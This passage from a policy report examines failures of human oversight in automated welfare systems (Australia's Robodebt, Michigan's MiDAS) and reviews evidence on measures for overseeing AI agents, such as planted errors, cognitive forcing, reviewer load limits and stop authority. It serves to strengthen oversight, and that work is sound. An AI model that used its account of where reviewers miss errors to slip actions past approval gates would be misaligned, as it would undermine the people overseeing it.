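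Under Robodebt, the department told people to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or accepted the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Wherever that average was too high for the benefit the person had been paid, the software raised a debt.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each, so the person appears to have failed to declare $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The person owed nothing, because the law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight.

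The department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken its officers 43 years at the old rate. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 notices a week, enough to cover them all in 43 weeks. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" at this stage (quoted in AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023).

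The people who received the notices became the only check on them, and the department made it difficult for them to find errors. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. It also asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

### Five years of warnings

Officials knew of the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but averaging was still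 a poor basis for demanding money.

In pilots in 2015, about 60 percent of people did not respond, so averaging, which officials later defended as a last resort, was going to be the usual outcome. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the department head, but a manager blocked it. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate debts properly.

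The department reported that about 80 percent of its initial letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 percent an error rate. Both sides treated a debt as evidence that the letter was right. These figures obscured the problem because the software had calculated many of those debts from the same unreliable average.

Outside checks failed too, partly because officials misled the people carrying them out. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system met legal requirements, and ministers then cited the report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues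 who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer the two for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

Individual appeals revealed the fault. In 2016 and 2017, members of an appeals tribunal set aside several debts calculated by averaging income, and in March 2017 one ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department corrected the cases it lost but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people could not easily use them. Losing an appeal does not by itself change a system's coded rules, and the Royal Commission called this system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for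 automated decision-making review body*.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that an average alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November the government stopped raising debts on that basis. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission considered the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. It was surely a factor in the scale, since officers working by the old method could not have produced 20,000 notices a week. But putting people back did not fix the scheme. Staff had run a manual version in 2015 that also averaged income when people failed to respond. In 2017 the minister had a manual step added before the software could calculate an averaged debt, but averaging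 continued for more than two years. Officers using the old method had protected people because they had to find out what someone had earned, and an employee who approves a calculation without that information cannot offer the same protection.

### MiDAS in Michigan

The US state of Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It did so without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. Some people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. A state audit in April 2016 found that the state unemployment agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported.

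The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in this period. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent of the findings it reviewed were wrong (both figures are from Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016). The agency has acknowledged that the automated process falsely accused about 20,000 people.

Michigan also reviewed about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had rechecked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5 percent), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of the reversals, the original decision had relied on averaging wages from employers' quarterly reports, much the same mistake as in Australia.

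The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, probably because they handled cases in which the evidence of fraud was stronger to begin with. Suppose that staff had instead seen the same mix of accusations as the computer, with 93 wrong and 7 right in every 100, and had let all 7 correct ones through. For 47.5 percent of the remaining accusations to be wrong, staff would have had to stop about 87 of the 93 wrong ones. That is hard to believe of a process that left nearly half of its findings wrong.

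The courts took years to decide what the state owed the people it had accused. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing started when the state took someone's money, not when it made the earlier finding of fraud. This mattered because many people did not learn of the accusation until the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages. In 2022 the same court held that people could seek damages if the state had violated their constitutional right to due process. The state paid out that autumn and has since chosen a contractor to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

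Returning fraud decisions to staff created a backlog when claims surged during the pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments in nearly 80 percent of them. At half an hour each, those cases would take one person about 200 working years. Requiring staff to make fraud findings prevents automatic accusations, but claimants may still go without money if nobody reviews their cases.

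### How long the faults ran

Faults in these two systems lasted far longer than those at trading firms or in AI tests.

| Case | Early sign of trouble | How long the fault ran | Who bore the first losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Emails 89 minutes before trading | 45 minutes | The firm |
| AISI's cyber tests | Security alert within three days | About three days | Outside organisations |
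| MiDAS | Local news reports in 2015 | 22 months of automatic decisions | People claiming benefits |
| Robodebt | Legal advice before launch | Over four years | People who had received benefits |

Speed explains part of the difference, since Knight's router caused heavy losses within minutes, but incentives probably explain more. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute and had a strong reason to stop. A false debt or fraud finding looked like a success to the agency that issued it, because the agency expected to collect money. Robodebt's designers had promised savings of over $1 billion, and officials who questioned the method put those savings at risk.

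Some Australian officials had noticed the fault before the scheme issued its first debt, so better fault detection would have achieved little. No one had both the authority and the will to halt the scheme.

### When officials keep the final say

Other governments have left the final decision to an official. Poland introduced software in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. A job-centre clerk could change the result. In Spain, police officers answer a set of questions about a woman who has reported violence by a partner, and a system called VioGén estimates her risk of further attacks. Officers could raise the estimate but not lower it. In both countries, officials mostly left the software's result unchanged.

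A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. Two hypothetical job centres each process 10,000 profiles and change 100 of them, all correctly, so both have an override rate of 1 percent. Experienced staff then interview 500 randomly chosen people from each centre whose profiles nobody changed.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong profiles among the 500 | 5 | 100 |
| Estimated wrong profiles left unchanged | 99 | 1,980 |
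| Share of wrong profiles that clerks corrected | 50% | 5% |

Town A has good software and clerks who catch about half of its few mistakes. Town B has poor software and almost no check on it. The override rate wouldn't show which town was which, but a few weeks of interviews would.

The interviewers should not see the software's answer first, or they may just agree with it. An agency could also ask some officials to record their own judgement before they see the result, then check how often they change it afterwards. Time per case and written reasons for changing results would help explain a low rate of changes. If clerks change many more results in one office than in another that serves similar people, local habits or pressure from managers may matter more than the software's accuracy.

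Spain's risk ratings are hard to check against later events because a woman rated at high risk receives more protection. If nobody attacks her, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. The evidence is clearer when a woman rated at low risk is attacked, although even a good system will produce some of these cases. Planting wrong scores among live cases would be dangerous, but police could plant them in training files based on closed cases. They would also need to review high ratings separately, because an officer who could not lower a score had no way to record that it was too high.

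Frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. US judges often depart from software that recommends whether to jail defendants before trial. In several places, they have done so mainly to detain people the software recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also overrode an AI often, but they did not target its discriminatory recommendations.

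### Green's case against human oversight policies

The evidence about judges comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), in which the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines, mostly from Europe and North America.

| What the policy does | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer |
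| Stresses the official's discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and explanations and training have not reliably produced it |

Green's second, more original argument is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool seem acceptable, so agencies adopt software that they would otherwise have to fix or reject. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, but still allowed judges to consult it when sentencing if they used their own discretion. Green finds this contradictory. There is no reason to show judges a score that must not affect the sentence, and if the score may affect the sentence, the court should have asked whether it was accurate enough.

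Oversight policies also shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The detective made the arrest using a system that the chief and the suppliers had provided, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first stage, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the tool improves decisions and that the planned form of human oversight works. If it cannot, it should not use the tool, even with a person in the loop. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case and may not use the tool until the public has reviewed the case and a democratic process has approved it.

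Robodebt supports this proposal but also shows a limit to it. A requirement to publish test results would have exposed the 95 percent figure before launch, and welfare groups could have explained why averaging fails for people with irregular work. But the written proposal that elected ministers approved concealed the scheme's central feature. Institutional oversight therefore needs someone who can inspect the tests and the code without relying on the agency's description of them.

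The best reply to Green is that the evidence counts against badly designed oversight more than against oversight in general. Green notes that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Reviewers are most likely to succeed when they can obtain facts that the software lacks, as Australia's old compliance officers could. Individual review is also the only stage at which an official can respond to unforeseen circumstances, so abolishing it would leave people with unusual lives worse off even if the agency had approved an excellent tool.

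Green accepts that better methods might improve oversight but leaves open by how much. Johann Laux suggested a way to find out on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast: organisations should test whether overseers act on their instructions instead of just recording that the instructions were issued. The World Economic Forum's July 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox* similarly proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system. This would give auditors a way to check whether oversight is "meaningful", which is otherwise a vague term. It is compatible with Green's first stage, which already requires evidence that the reviewers can do the job. While that evidence is missing, Green would keep the tool out of use, whereas most of the policies in the review allow it as long as a person is present.

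### Rules for government AI and agents

American federal rules now include part of what Green asked for. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers most federal agencies outside national security. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must:

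- test the system and assess its likely effects before deployment;
- monitor its performance afterwards;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected a way to appeal.

Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were supposed to stop using systems that fell short, though an agency's chief AI officer could grant a waiver. The memorandum is stricter than a rule that only requires a person in the loop, since it also requires testing and a way to appeal. It does not require public approval, which is Green's second stage, or set a minimum detection rate or a minimum time per decision. An agency could also test a system honestly and ignore the result, as the Australian department did in 2014.

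Agents make it harder to say which uses of AI require human oversight. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration made AI agents available to its staff for work such as reviewing products before they reach the market and planning inspections. Use is voluntary, and officials remain responsible for the decisions. But an agent that selects the documents an official reads can influence a decision without formally recommending anything, and the official may have no way of knowing what it left out. In a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, only a licensed clinician may decide that a treatment does not qualify for cover. This condition is clearer because it applies to a specific harmful outcome, but it doesn't specify how long the clinician must spend on each case.

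A wider definition would bring more agents within the rules. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by an Australian Senate committee, counts systems that recommend a decision, guide an official through the facts or automate part of the fact-finding. This would include software even when an official signs the final letter. But it could also include a simple search tool, so the duties would have to vary with the risk.

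The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The framework would include a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation and access for independent experts to the underlying rules. The commission also called for a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider the framework and a statutory auditor. Such an auditor could have compared a sample of Robodebt's averages with real payslips, as the department had done with its own calculations in 2014, and published the result without the department's permission.

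## Tests of measures to make oversight work

When an audit shows that reviewers are missing errors, the institution has to decide what to change. The main proposals are to plant errors for reviewers to catch, make people think before they see the AI's answer, limit each reviewer's workload, have staff practise without the system, and give them more authority. The evidence for these measures varies widely, and much of it comes from work without AI agents.

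### Planted errors at airports

Airports have planted fake threats on a large scale. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image, and if it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

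Threat image projection is meant to measure how well screeners detect threats and to keep them alert. There is good evidence that it measures detection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items on average. When a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 percent higher, which would raise a 79 percent chance of passing to about 85 percent.

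Screeners caught more projections than smuggled items, so a score on planted errors probably overstates how many real errors a reviewer catches. Individual scores also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues advise against letting a score affect anyone's job unless at least 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 projections per screener. The invented company with 200 agents could plant 100 errors a day, or about 11 per reviewer per shift, so a reviewer would need about 19 shifts to see 214.

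Whether planting keeps people alert is less clear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports experiments in which people detected fewer targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did, partly because they looked at fewer objects in each image. Planting should therefore help by making threats more common, but the airport projected threats onto only about 2.9 percent of bags, so they were still rare. The study also had no comparison group without projections. Screeners detected a larger share of the projections over the four years, possibly because they improved or because they came to recognise the images.

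Unrealistic images are a further problem because screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections, and 34 percent of the projections showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in trays and 8 percent for bags.

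### Planted errors in AI output

Realistic errors are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so the researchers made them harder, partly by deleting text such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. An employer testing an approval gate could similarly remove the departure airport from a travel request.

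*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could detect errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those four points off. They seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI's rating was wrong (21 percent of the time) or correct (17 percent). Keeping a sound rating is sensible when the AI is wrong, but a reviewer at an approval gate who notices a problem also has to block the action. Employers should therefore record what reviewers do about planted errors as well as whether they notice them.

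Like Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the *EduPanel* experiment measured detection and did not test whether regular planting improves it.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate to a meal and choose a substitute. One version showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another asked people to decide before seeing it and then let them change their answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI was wrong in a quarter of cases.

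| How people worked | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people did even better on those cases without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject some good advice, and that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

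People found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less, although the difference in liking could be due to chance. Those who trusted the AI most tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are a poor way to choose a review screen. The clearest gains were among people who enjoy demanding thinking, and they may need the least help.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people finding the shortest path through a network or correcting spelling relied less on wrong suggestions when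 shown part of an explanation than when shown none. According to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better, so withholding information is not always the best way to make people think.

The order of advice may matter less in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors in both groups diagnosed better than those using conventional resources, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone.

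*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that most closely resembles overseeing an agent. The researchers gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three of the plans. Before giving feedback, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

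People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered changes accepted the most. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions, so the apparent benefit depends on the analysis used. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

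Deciding first takes much longer than reading a request, so it may be worthwhile for a large payment but not for hundreds of routine commands a day.

### Limits on reviewer load

A good review screen helps little if the reviewer has no time to read it. Reid and colleagues propose limiting each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each level of risk. Organisations would decide when to slow or pause agents by tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time per review, escalation and override rates, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues report no trial of this proposal.

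To find a suitable limit, an organisation could have staff judge past cases with ample time, then slip similar cases into normal work. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the two results to see what reviewers miss under pressure. Suppose the invented company found that detection dropped sharply when a reviewer handled more than 80 requests an hour. Its three reviewers could then handle 240 of the 300 requests that arrive each hour. The company would have to add a fourth reviewer, escalate fewer actions or slow its agents by a fifth.

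Reviewers may also learn to meet the targets without reviewing carefully. If managers set a minimum time per review, reviewers can leave a request open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes rise. This measure is harder to fake by waiting, but it is also untested, and reviewers could still open documents without reading them.

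### Sharing out a night's reviewing hours

An institution that limits its reviewers' workload must choose between checking every case briefly and checking fewer cases more carefully. The invented insurer's two reviewers have a combined 20 hours a night for 6,000 claims. They can spend 12 seconds on every claim or two minutes on each of the 600 that software ranks as riskiest. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 settlements are wrong, and reviewers catch 15 percent of errors in 12 seconds and 60 percent in two minutes.

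Checking everything catches 18 errors. The result of checking only the riskiest tenth depends on how many of the errors the software puts there.

| Share of errors in the selected tenth | Errors reviewers see | Errors they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 12 | 7 |
| 25% | 30 | 18 |
| 50% | 60 | 36 |
| 80% | 96 | 58 |

Careful review of the selected claims is better when

*s* > *d*₁ / *d*₂,

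where *s* is the share of errors in the selected group, *d*₁ is the detection rate for a brief check and *d*₂ is the rate for a careful one. Here the threshold is 15/60, or 25 percent. If a brief check caught 30 percent of errors, the threshold would be 50 percent. The insurer therefore has to measure both the software's ranking and its reviewers' performance at each speed.

The ranking can also be good on average but useless for a new fault. Suppose the software gives low risk scores to the claims with the misread invoice layout, and 12 of them are settled wrongly each hour. Reviewers who see only the riskiest tenth of claims would never find the fault. Reviewers who check every claim for 12 seconds would catch the first error after about 33 minutes on average, if brief checks caught this fault as often as others. But if finding the error required reading the whole invoice, they might never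 catch it either.

A compromise is to reserve a tenth of the careful reviews, 60 a night, for claims chosen at random from the other 5,400. If the ranking puts half the errors in the top tenth, reviewers would catch three or four fewer errors a night. The random sample would contain fewer than one error a night but about 20 in a month, enough for a rough check on the ranking if reviewers examined those claims thoroughly.

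An experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that withholding the AI's advice on uncertain cases reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians wrongly ruled out a problem. An institution should therefore check which kinds of errors increase as well as whether the total falls.

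### Practice without the system

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that airport screeners need both initial and recurrent computer-based training to detect prohibited items well. International rules require this training. The studies support regular practice at finding threats, but they do not show how often someone who works with AI should work without it.

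Medical studies have mainly examined the problem rather than tested remedies. The Polish colonoscopy study found a possible decline in doctors' skills, but it did not assign some doctors to regular sessions without AI, so it cannot show whether such practice would have prevented the decline.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the insurer, each reviewer could settle three claims from scratch every night. At 20 minutes a claim, that would take one hour of a ten-hour shift. Comparing the results with the agent's could also reveal errors, so the exercise would be useful even if the reviewers' skills were not declining. The drawbacks are greater in an understaffed hospital, where unassisted work could mean longer waits or missed diagnoses.

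### Training, time and the power to refuse

Skilled reviewers may still defer to the system. Passi and Singh advise organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool, reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect, or switch to manual work.

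The evidence on training is mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the general public, but they had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may how the academy selects students. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that training overseers and showing them how confident the system is seem to have inconsistent benefits.

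Warnings do not always work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that warning people about AI bias and error made them less likely to adopt the AI's biases. But participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI despite a warning. They earned nothing for resisting discrimination, so warnings may need to be combined with incentives.

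Giving people more time may help, but its effect is hard to isolate. *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but also took longer, so some of the gain could have come from the extra time.

None of these studies varied reviewers' power to stop the system, so they do not show how much that power changes behaviour. Accidents suggest that formal power is not enough. Patriot crews could abort a missile in flight, and Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected the router, but neither acted in time. The experiment on correcting AI suggestions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the effort of refusing matters too. If reviewers can approve with one click but must give a written reason to refuse, they will probably refuse less often, whatever their formal authority.

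### Which measures have been tested on working agents

None of the studies above is a controlled trial of these measures on AI agents in a working institution.

| Measure | Main evidence | Closest test to agents at work |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Live airport screening | Paid testers approving a coding agent's commands |
| Forced reflection | Online experiments | Online participants reviewing AI plans |
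| Limits on load | Queueing theory and simulations | None; Reid and colleagues offer a proposal |
| Practice without AI | Recurrent training of airport screeners | Colonoscopy before and after AI, without a test of practice |
| Training and authority | Experiments and comparisons of groups | Cadets receiving AI advice in a simulated task |

Automated reviewers, staged release and kill switches are already in use, but the evidence for them does not come from controlled trials on agents either.

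A company could inexpensively test a load limit on real agents by randomly assigning reviewers to a normal or reduced load and planting the same kinds of harmless errors in both groups' work. If the normal-load group caught 14 percent of the planted errors, about 130 errors per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 28 percent in the reduced-load group. The company would need more errors if a few reviewers accounted for most of the results, but by planting 100 a day it could have several times as many within two weeks.
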